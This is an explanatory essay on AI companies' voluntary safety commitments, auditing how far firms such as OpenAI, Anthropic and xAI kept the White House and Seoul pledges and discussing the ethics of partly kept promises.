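# How AI developers should handle voluntary commitments they can only partly honour

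## What AI developers promise and why they fall short

In AI governance, a voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to do or refrain from doing something, made when no law required it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made many such commitments since 2023. They have promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, guard the models against theft, publish the test results and, in some cases, stop work if safeguards were not ready in time. Governments brokered some of these promises, and companies wrote others on their own.

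AI developers have an uneven record of keeping their commitments. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). A shortfall is the difference between what a commitment requires and what the company has done. A company is in partial compliance if, while the promise still stands, it does some of what it promised, or does all of it late or in weaker form.

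California can now also enforce some of the rules that AI developers set for themselves. Since January 2026, a state law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a policy on severe risks and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the companies still choose what goes into the policy.

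### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

Two of the eight items in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* concern safety. The companies promised to have both their own staff and outside experts red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous or unwanted behaviour. They also promised to work toward sharing information about risks with governments and with each other. Two more items concern security. The companies promised to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's controls. The other four items concern trust.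 The companies promised to give users a way to tell that audio or images came from AI, publish a report on every significant new model, prioritize research on harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer.

These items vary widely in how tightly they bind. Anyone can check whether a company published a report on a new model, but it is hard to show that it failed to "prioritize" research. The scope of the commitments also changed within two months. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July text covered only models more powerful than any the industry had yet released, while the September text covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Under the July wording, a company that trailed the leaders could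 release its strongest model yet without the commitments applying to it. The September wording covered such a model but still left out any model weaker than the company's best, however many people used it. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four others joined later. The text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats all eight White House items in condensed form and adds commitments on severe risks. Each signatory would set thresholds at which a severe risk from a model would be intolerable, explain how it had chosen them, check how close its models had come to them, and describe the safeguards that would keep the risk below them.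 If no safeguard could do that, the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company also had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in 2025.

The Seoul commitments let signatories withhold details where publishing them would raise risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, though signatories should still share those details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Signatories may also change their approaches over time, but they must then tell the public what changed and why. Rewriting a framework therefore does not by itself break the commitments, but doing so without publicly explaining the reasons does.

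### Safety frameworks and the if-then form

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it measures severe risks from its models and what it does about them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve such policies. All twelve contain safeguards for deployed models, some form of oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk, and nine give conditions for halting deployment. Only eight give conditions for halting development, and only seven commit the company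 to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. Testing that doesn't do this can make a model look safer than it is, so the policy's other measures may never be triggered. The counts also don't measure how firm the commitments are. METR counts xAI's policy among those with thresholds, but the policy describes measures that the company "may utilize".

Most of these policies rest on if-then commitments, promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards must be in place. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through an example. A developer names a tripwire, in this case a model's ability to coach a malicious person who lacks deep expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer promises to deploy any model with that ability only where a determined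 user would reliably fail to get such help, and to store its weights only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. If it cannot do both, it neither deploys nor keeps the model, which in practice probably means pausing development once tests suggest that the tripwire is near. Because the tests are easier than the real task, the developer can act before the model clearly has the ability.

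Conditional commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about the future can accept the same promise. Someone who expects dangerous models soon can expect safeguards soon, and someone who thinks dangerous models will never arrive can expect developers to do little beyond testing. OpenAI's framework sets two such conditions. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

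The frameworks keep changing. METR's December 2025 comparison used a version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that the company has since rewritten. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has sections on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review, plus an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

It helps to sort the commitments from all three sources by what they constrain, because this largely determines how anyone could tell whether a company had kept them.

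| What the promise binds | Example | What would settle whether the company kept it |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome | Severe risks stay below a threshold (Seoul) | A risk estimate, which experts may dispute |
| A safeguard | Only staff who need the weights can reach them (White House) | An inspection of the company's systems |
| Resources | Continual investment in better risk assessment (Seoul) | Budgets and staffing records |
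| A procedure | Red-teaming for every major release in scope (White House) | Records of the tests |
| Disclosure | A report on each significant new model (White House) | A search for the report |
| A conditional pause | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot hold the risk down (Seoul) | Nothing until the condition arises, then evidence that work stopped |

Outsiders can check only the promises in the disclosure row without the company's help. This is probably one reason companies scored worst on model weight security when Wang and colleagues assessed them on public evidence. An if-then commitment spans several rows, and a company can keep one part of it while missing another.

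### Why companies promise what nobody compels

Anthropic (2026) explained its motives in unusual detail when it announced version 3.0 of the RSP. One was to restrain itself. The company hoped that making safeguards a condition of training or launching a model would force its large and growing staff to build them in time. It credits the policy with its filters against chemical and biological weapons content, which it built to meet its own standard and switched on in May 2025. Anthropic is judging itself here, but it names a specific safeguard and a date.

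Anthropic also hoped that rivals would copy the policy and that lawmakers would borrow from it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. A company that has already written a workable rule has some influence over the compulsory version, and its promise may also make the compulsory version seem less urgent. Companies have continued to make voluntary commitments under a new administration. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that six companies signed a new voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, and that President Trump called it "morally binding".

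Customers and investors give developers a commercial reason to make safety promises. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares, Anthropic warned that failing to put adequate safety measures in place could bring "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Published promises are also a way to attract recruits who care about safety and can change employers. All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and they said in Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* that they left because they wanted to build a safety-first company.

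Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action while the company changes nothing, since voluntary measures carry no penalty. A company's motive for making a promise probably affects what happens to it under strain. A promise made to reassure the public has achieved much of its purpose by the day after the announcement, whereas one meant to discipline the company's own staff works only for as long as management keeps it.

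### Where shortfalls come from

Some promises require things that nobody yet knows how to do. When Anthropic explained why its highest safety levels had become a problem, it cited a RAND report on protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers. RAND judged that level of security "currently not possible" and thought achieving it would probably require help from the national security community. On misuse, the Carnegie Endowment said in 2024 that getting a model to refuse harmful requests reliably, without training it to refuse nearly everything, was an open problem with no date for a solution.

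A company may be able to keep a promise but find that doing so takes far more money and time than it expected. In August 2026 OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, a model then in training, might reach its "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. A security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had already raised concern. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes "significant costs and delays" to research from the tighter security, and new monitoring that added an estimated 20% to the computing it covered. OpenAI accepted these costs and delays, so this was not a shortfall, but a company with less money or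 a rival closer behind might have decided otherwise.

Other promises depend on a second party. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The developer and the tester must agree on terms for such testing, so an outsider who sees only that access is missing cannot tell whether the company refused or the two sides were still negotiating.

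Some commitments are worded so that nobody can measure compliance. The White House signatories "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and reasonable people could argue indefinitely about whether a given company has done that. Wang and colleagues found no decidable criteria in the text and had to break it into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score any company. Better drafting would help there, but Anthropic ran into a related difficulty even though its thresholds for biological risk were fairly specific. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not establish that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they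 finish.

Sometimes a company simply does not do what it said it would. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, showed in December 2025 that four of the original Seoul signatories, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute, had still not published a safety framework, many months after the deadline. A company can easily write such a document, at little cost compared with training a model, and twelve other companies had done so. Neglect is the most likely explanation, though the companies may have had reasons they did not publish.

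These causes overlap in practice. In the RAND example, the commitment is impossible for one company acting alone, but if a government could help, meeting it depends on that help. A company explaining its own shortfall also has an incentive to choose the most excusable cause, so there is reason to ask for evidence of the obstacle as well as a description of it.

### The options when full compliance is out of reach

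A company that is struggling to do everything it promised can comply in full anyway, comply in part and say so, comply in part silently, reinterpret the commitment, revise it openly, or withdraw. These options differ in safety, meaning how much protection stays in place, and in honesty, meaning whether people outside the company can tell what it is now doing.

A developer can honour a commitment in full only where the obstacle is money or time. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 comes close to an example. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who presented the pause as keeping an old promise: "we always said we would take action".

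A company that only partly keeps a commitment may have the same safeguards in place whether or not it admits the shortfall. But admitting it lets those who relied on the promise reconsider, such as an engineer who took a job because of it, a customer who signed a contract, a government that held off legislating, or a rival that made the same promise. Anthropic's risk reports are one place to disclose shortfalls, since the company has committed to describing in them any gap between its own measures and those it recommends for the whole industry. However, falling short of a recommendation is easier to admit than breaking a promise.

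A company can legitimately reinterpret a commitment when the text is truly unclear, but the reinterpretation is suspect if the company settles on the convenient reading after learning what compliance would require. In May 2026 OpenAI published a policy saying it would give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers, as Forlini reports. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law and pointed to its Preparedness Framework, under which it had assessed the models. According to the Midas Project, the watchdog group that raised the complaint, that framework includes no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI may be reading the May policy as a description of its practice, or it may have complied in part without saying so, and outsiders cannot tell which. Anthropic considered a comparable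 move for its own higher safety levels, which it had left largely undefined. It could have defined them so that compliance was easy, but it decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

Anthropic published its reasons when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, but the rewrite also dropped a pledge never to train a model without a guarantee of adequate safety measures, as NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* reported. A revision that weakens or removes a promise is a withdrawal, whatever the company calls it. Withdrawing a promise openly is more honest than silently keeping only part of it, but it may leave the public with less protection than if the company had quietly kept most of what it promised.

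## Working out what was promised and how much has been kept

Before choosing among these options, a company has to establish what it promised and how much of that it has delivered. A critic has to do the same before judging the company's choice. This is hard because commitments are often loosely worded, companies revise them, and people tend to remember a promise as broader than its wording. Companies and critics can follow the same procedure, though the company can see far more of the evidence.

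### How to audit a commitment

The auditor first saves the exact text and the dates on which it applied. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, five of them from 2026. Someone judging what Anthropic did in December 2025 should use version 2.2, from May 2025, not the February 2026 rewrite. Old versions are also the only way to see what a company has dropped. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve frameworks for the nonprofit SaferAI and found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. When a company publishes no change log, outsiders cannot easily tell a reasonable adaptation from a weaker promise.

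The next step is to list the separate duties, since one item often contains several. In the White House item on model weights, for example, the companies promised to limit access to staff whose jobs require it, run a program to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in a suitably secure environment. A company could do the first and neglect the rest. Any deadline or condition attached to a duty belongs in the list too.

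The auditor then picks a test for each duty whose result someone could observe. It is best to pick the test before looking at the evidence, because afterwards it is easy to settle on one that the company is already known to pass or fail. For restricted access, the test might be whether every account that can read the weights belongs to someone in an approved role. An outsider cannot see the accounts and may have to check instead whether the company has published an access policy, which is a weaker test because the company can pass it without following the policy.

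The auditor records the evidence for each duty, including its date and who supplied it, and then gives a verdict. The verdict needs more options than "yes" and "no", because the company may have performed the duty late or in part, the duty may not apply to it or may not be due yet, or nobody outside the company may know whether it was performed. Entering "no" in that last case would accuse the company of a failure without evidence.

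Finally, the auditor notes what the company led people to believe beyond the text. The evidence includes the company's own summaries of the promise, how staff and journalists understood it at the time, and whether the company corrected them. The auditor should keep this finding separate from the verdict on the text, because a company that encouraged people to expect more than it wrote down may have kept its literal promise and still misled those who relied on it. But a company doesn't owe people things they hoped for if it never suggested them.

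### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues carried out the most thorough audit of this kind, covering all sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments. They scored each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the wording of the commitments, giving 480 scores in all. They searched the companies' reports, policies and blog posts for evidence published by 31 December 2024, and used an AI search tool to catch what they had missed. A company got one point for an indicator if its own published material showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise.

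Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. The researchers name the commitments' ambiguous wording as a core source of disagreement. One person's verdict on a vague commitment therefore deserves limited confidence, even when that person has read everything available.

Wang and colleagues gave the sixteen companies an average score of 52%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the first seven companies had signed almost a year and a half before it. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association concerned with AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which they would probably have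 done anyway to sell the models. None got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven of the sixteen at zero. These figures are uncertain because they include a zero for Palantir, a data analytics company, which has full marks in the detailed table that Wang and colleagues published. If the table is correct, the average is 23% and ten companies scored zero. The overall average also varies between 52% and 54% across versions of the paper, partly because of this discrepancy.

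How the commitments are weighted matters more. The headline score gives each indicator the same weight, so public reporting, with seven indicators, counts three and a half times as much as rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which has two. If each of the eight commitments counts equally, the average falls to 49% and Microsoft overtakes Google.

Neither method accounts for how much harm a failure could do. Suppose an auditor decides that the security of model weights should make up half the score, because a company cannot take back a stolen model. The last column below shows the resulting scores.

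| Company | Indicators count equally | Commitments count equally | Weight security alone | Weight security counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 85% | 67% | 76% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 77% | 67% | 74% |
| Google | 77% | 72% | 33% | 57% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 74% | 67% | 70% |
| Amazon | 67% | 61% | 33% | 52% |
| Meta | 67% | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| Apple | 13% | 11% | 0% | 7% |

Amazon and Meta have the same headline score but end up 15 points apart. That may not be fair to Meta, because the commitment covers only proprietary and unreleased weights. Meta was then giving away the weights of its main models, so it had less to protect.

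Duties that don't apply to a company can also raise its score. Fourteen companies got the full score for marking AI-made audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Those companies each got four points this way, as many as Apple earned in total. Leaving out the four indicators for this duty would lower the average score from 53% to about 47%.

### What a score built on public disclosure cannot show

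A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have done nothing, or it may have done the work without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft in detail. The scores directly document partial disclosure, though *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, a 2026 paper on the political economy of AI, cites the study as documenting "widespread partial compliance". Some of the silence is still hard to excuse, since for each indicator on weight security at least one company published enough to earn the point.

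Scores can also be too favourable to the company. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even where the company's other conduct worked against them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The researchers also excluded journalism, leaks and outside analysis, for fairness, so that every company could control its own score. This meant that a company's critics could not lower its score.

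The study also cannot show whether the promises changed anything. A company that had been rewarding people for reporting security flaws since long before 2023 would earn the same points as one that started doing so to honour its commitment. To tell the two apart, an auditor would need to know what each company was doing before it signed.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

It should be easier to check whether companies published a safety framework by the summit in France. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025, but the number of companies that missed it depends on what counts as a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not published one. METR lists six with no framework and treats IBM and Samsung separately because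 each had published something related.

| Position on METR's list in December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Framework published after a delay | Nvidia, xAI |
| Related document only | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Nothing published | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

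Nvidia is in the second row because an earlier version of the list, from when xAI had only a draft, shows METR still waiting for Nvidia's framework. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had still not published frameworks by 3 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models, under which developers supply a framework to EU officials, so it may have an unpublished framework. That would not satisfy the Seoul commitment, which was to publish one.

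xAI's case is harder to classify. The company released a draft in February 2025, but *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article in the newsletter Model Republic, describes it as consisting largely of placeholders. xAI then set itself a deadline of 10 May for a final version and missed that as well, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. xAI (2025) dated its fuller framework 20 August, six months after the summit.

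The Seoul signatories had promised a framework that would demonstrate how they had met the other commitments. xAI's February 2025 document would pass a check that asked only whether a document existed, but it was a set of placeholders and could not demonstrate this. The fairest verdict on the duty to publish is therefore "met late". xAI has kept revising the document since, and its conduct after 30 June should be assessed against xAI (2026), the version that took effect on that date.

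Having a framework is also only part of what the companies promised at Seoul. The Midas Project (2025) found just after the deadline that most of the original sixteen signatories had not fully kept the promise, including Meta, which had published a framework. METR found in December 2025 that the policies of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI still had no conditions for halting development, even though every signatory had promised not to develop a model whose risks it could not hold down.

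Thresholds are a weak point even in the fuller frameworks. The Seoul text archived by AGORA includes a note that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Yet Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on how they defined the level of risk they would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

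The same assessment gives overall scores ranging from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. These scores should be read more carefully, because Stelling and colleagues took their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Those may well be the right standards for AI, but the companies never promised at Seoul to meet them. A low score is therefore a reason to want better frameworks, but only the criteria that match a Seoul duty can help show that a company broke its word.

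### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company pledged that, over the following four years, this work would get 20% of the compute it had "secured to date". Compute is computing power, which for an AI company mostly means access to specialised chips. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 people left, after both its leaders resigned.

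Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, reported that OpenAI never kept the pledge. About six people familiar with the team's work told him that its budget never came close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and leadership routinely turned down the team's requests for more in between. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to him, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

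Whether this was a breach depends on how much OpenAI had promised and by when. One of Kahn's sources said the company never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last year.

Some invented figures show how much the wording matters. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, and had 100, 200, 400 and 800 units available in the four years that followed, respectively.

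| What the pledge might mean | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the July 2023 amount, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 20% of the July 2023 amount, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| 20% of the July 2023 amount, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 20% of each year's compute | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

The most demanding reading of the pledge requires fifteen times as much compute as the least demanding. The phrase "secured to date" rules out the last row because it fixes the base at what OpenAI had in July 2023. Of the remaining readings, the most natural is 20 units in total. On that reading, the pledge gets easier to keep as OpenAI grows, since 20 units would be only 2.5% of its compute in the fourth year. OpenAI could keep the pledge in full while giving this research a shrinking share of its resources.

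Many people thought the promise was bigger than this. The entrepreneur Liron Shapira wrote that month, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, that OpenAI would dedicate 20% of its compute to the team. OpenAI encouraged this broader reading, at least in places. ConductAtlas, a site that archives company documents, has a copy of an OpenAI page that includes the phrase "committing 20% of our compute" but omits the words that fixed the total from which the 20% was calculated.

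There is also a dispute about who was supposed to get the compute. In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI wrote that the commitment was always meant for "safety efforts happening across our company, not just to a specific team", and that it was still upholding it. This has some support in the original announcement, where OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI pledged the compute to work on controlling superintelligent systems, which is much narrower than safety work in general. If any safety work counts, including routine testing of products before release, OpenAI could meet the pledge without devoting any extra compute to the problem it named.

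Judged by its wording, the commitment is not yet due. The four years run until July 2027, and if OpenAI was allowed to leave most of the compute to the end, a small allocation in the first ten months did not break it. If the team's share was as small as Kahn's sources suggest, and no other team was doing the promised work, OpenAI had fallen behind an even schedule. An article listed on daily.dev, which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker, puts the team's share at 1–2% of compute, but it is unclear from the summary what total this refers to. To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to publish how much compute it had in July 2023, how much it has since used on the problem, and which projects it is counting.

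Judged by the impression it gave, OpenAI did much worse. It announced the figure together with the team, as a sign of how seriously it took the problem, then refused the team's requests and closed the team within a year. People who joined the team or praised the company because of the pledge had good reason to expect otherwise, and OpenAI could have corrected them in July 2023 with a sentence or two.

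### Signs of a bad audit

An audit is suspect if the company chose the tests. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that this is normal for frontier developers, which write the commitments, define the risks, pick the criteria and interpret the results. Outside graders can also end up relying on what the companies tell them. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented", but bases this on Anthropic's own answer to a survey. Such an answer is worth recording as long as the reader can see who gave it.

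Another bad sign is an auditor who counts statements as actions. Salesforce claimed credit for rewarding outsiders who find flaws, but Wang and colleagues gave it no point because it had not said that the reward scheme covered its AI systems. They gave all sixteen companies a point for joining a forum where they could share information about risks, as the text required, but only seven earned the further point for a forum that demonstrably shares such information. xAI says its December 2025 framework complies with California law, and an auditor should record that as xAI's opinion.

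A good average can also hide a failure to keep the most important promise. A company that kept 29 promises out of 30 would score 97%, even if the one it broke was the promise to stop development when its safeguards were inadequate. The auditor can prevent this by naming the most important promises before scoring begins and reporting the verdict on each separately, before any total.

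## Deciding whether to keep part of a commitment

A company can use an audit to find out how far it has fallen short, but not to decide whether the part it can still deliver is worth delivering. That decision depends on how much protection each part provides and on what the company owes the people it made the promise to.

### How protection rises with effort

Some commitments are proportional, meaning that each extra bit of effort adds roughly the same benefit. A company that promised to investigate every report of a security flaw and investigates 80% of them has delivered roughly 80% of the benefit, as long as the reports it didn't investigate weren't the most serious ones.

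A threshold commitment brings little or no benefit until effort reaches a certain level. If a company promises to let government experts test a model before release but gives them access the day after, their findings can't affect the decision to release it.

In an interdependent commitment, the value of one part depends on whether the company carries out another part. In an if-then commitment, for example, the company switches on safeguards only when a test shows danger, so the safeguards are useless if nobody runs the test.

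How much protection a partly kept commitment gives can depend on the threat. Suppose a company promises to close ten routes by which a thief could reach its model weights. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.2 if the route is open and 0.01 if it is closed, and the attempts are independent. An attacker who tries every route fails only if all ten attempts fail, so with *k* routes closed the chance of a break-in is 1 − 0.8^(10−*k*) × 0.99^*k*.

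| Attacker | No routes closed | Eight closed | All ten closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries every route | 89% | 41% | 10% |
| Tries one route at random | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Tries one route known to be open, if there is one | 20% | 20% | 1% |

The commitment is proportional against the attacker who picks a route at random, because each closure lowers the risk by 1.9 percentage points. It is a threshold commitment against the attacker who knows which routes are open, because the first eight closures don't lower the risk at all. If the attacker tries every route, the early closures help least. The first lowers the risk by less than 3 points and the last by 17, so a company that stops at eight has done 80% of the work for about 61% of the benefit.

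A company therefore needs to know whom it is defending against before it can judge how much partial compliance helps. Capable thieves look for the weak point first, so the bottom row is probably the best guide to the most serious attackers. Closing eight routes could still help against them if it frees guards to watch the other two. The company should also be careful how it admits the shortfall, because publishing which routes are still open would let thieves go straight to one instead of guessing.

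### When a missing part spoils the rest

When a company can't carry out its whole plan, carrying out as much of it as it can may be a mistake. *The General Theory of Second Best* (Lipsey and Lancaster, 1956, reprinted 1973) showed that when a policymaker cannot meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting all the others is not necessarily the best remaining policy. In a standard example, a monopolist whose factory pollutes keeps output low to keep prices high, which also limits the pollution. If a government breaks up the monopoly but can't control the pollution, people may end up worse off.

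Safety testing can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing serious harm if released with no safeguards, 4% with basic safeguards and 1% with strong ones (these figures are invented). A company currently does no testing and puts basic safeguards on every model, so the risk from a dangerous one is 4%. It promises to test every model thoroughly, put strong safeguards on those that look dangerous, and remove the basic ones from the rest because they annoy ordinary users.

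If the tests catch 95% of dangerous models, the risk falls to about 1.5%. But if the company cuts the testing short and catches only 40%, the risk rises to 6.4%, because most dangerous models are released with no safeguards. The new plan is better than having no tests only if the tests catch more than two thirds of dangerous models. The company would do better to depart from its plan a second time and leave the basic safeguards on models that pass, which would bring the risk with the weak tests down to 2.8%.

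Economists disagree about how far to apply this result. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, disputes Ng's argument that, when neither the best nor the second-best outcome is achievable, meeting the ideal conditions one at a time is optimal under quite general circumstances. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* describes the theory as "filling imaginary economic boxes". That criticism partly applies here, since a company will rarely have figures as neat as the ones above and could use the mere possibility of harm as an excuse for doing nothing. A reasonable approach is to carry out the feasible part of the commitment unless someone can say specifically how it would do harm.

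*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* argues that the result bears not only on economic policy but also on which moral principles people should adopt. If so, "get as close as possible to what you promised" is not obviously the right moral rule and needs a defence based on what promises are for.

### What a promise owes to those who relied on it

In a 1998 book, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave an influential account of why promises bind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theories of the Common Law of Contracts* quotes its main principles. One requires people to take care not to create reasonable but false expectations about what they will do, when they have good reason to believe that others would lose significantly by relying on those expectations.

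Scanlon's Principle F is stricter and covers promises proper. It applies when one party deliberately leads another to expect that it will do something, knows that the other wants to be assured of this, and acts to give that assurance, and when both parties know all this. The first party must then do what it said unless the other agrees to release it or there is some special justification.

The two principles differ in what they require of someone who wants to back out. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), a teaching summary of Scanlon's argument, explains that a person who has merely raised expectations can give a warning or make up the loss, whereas Principle F requires a person who has made a promise to do what they promised, even if nobody has acted on it. In Scanlon's example, a man asks someone to promise not to reveal an embarrassing secret. The man would have acted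 the same way without the promise, but breaking it would still wrong him.

AI companies made their commitments to several audiences and may owe them different things. The Biden White House sought assurances and got them, so Principle F fits well. It also fits an engineer who asked about a company's safety policy at an interview and took the job because of the answer. A rival that planned its own safety spending around the policy probably never sought an assurance, so the company may owe it only a timely warning of any change. It is less clear whether Principle F covers the public. Companies address their commitments to the public and know that many people want the assurance, but most people have never heard of the commitments and so can't share the knowledge that the principle requires.

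Scanlon considers a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one. His Principle F creates no duty to keep that promise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) calls very counterintuitive. Applied to AI, Principle F would mean that the least trusted company owed the public the least. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, also objects that Scanlon's approach leaves some people unable to make binding promises when they clearly can.

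Passi (2023) proposes an alternative to Scanlon's account in *Promising by Normative Assurance*. Passi argues that a promisor assures the other person that failing to perform would wrong them, whether or not they expect performance. In Passi's example, Abe, an unreliable friend, promises to help an artist install an exhibition. The artist accepts but doesn't believe him, then gradually comes to trust him and hires nobody else. On Passi's account, Abe was bound even before the artist trusted him. This account fits public commitments better than Scanlon's because a company can't escape its promise by pointing out that sceptics never believed it.

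### When keeping the promise becomes impossible

Many philosophers accept that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. A company might use this to argue that an impossible commitment no longer binds it at all. Thomas Hobbes took a more demanding view in *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). He thought that promising something known to be impossible creates no agreement, but that if the thing proves impossible only later, the promisor still owes its value. If the promisor cannot provide that value either, they owe "the unfeigned endeavour of performing as much as is possible".

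On this view, a company that cannot fully honour a commitment still has a duty to honour the part it can, at least where that part does some good. For example, a company that cannot yet protect its model weights against the most capable state attackers must still do what it can to protect them against everyone else.

Hobbes also argued that an obstacle someone could have raised before making a promise shouldn't excuse them from keeping it. AI companies knew in 2023 that security was expensive and that they had competitors, so a company that cites competition, as Anthropic has, has to identify something that changed afterwards.

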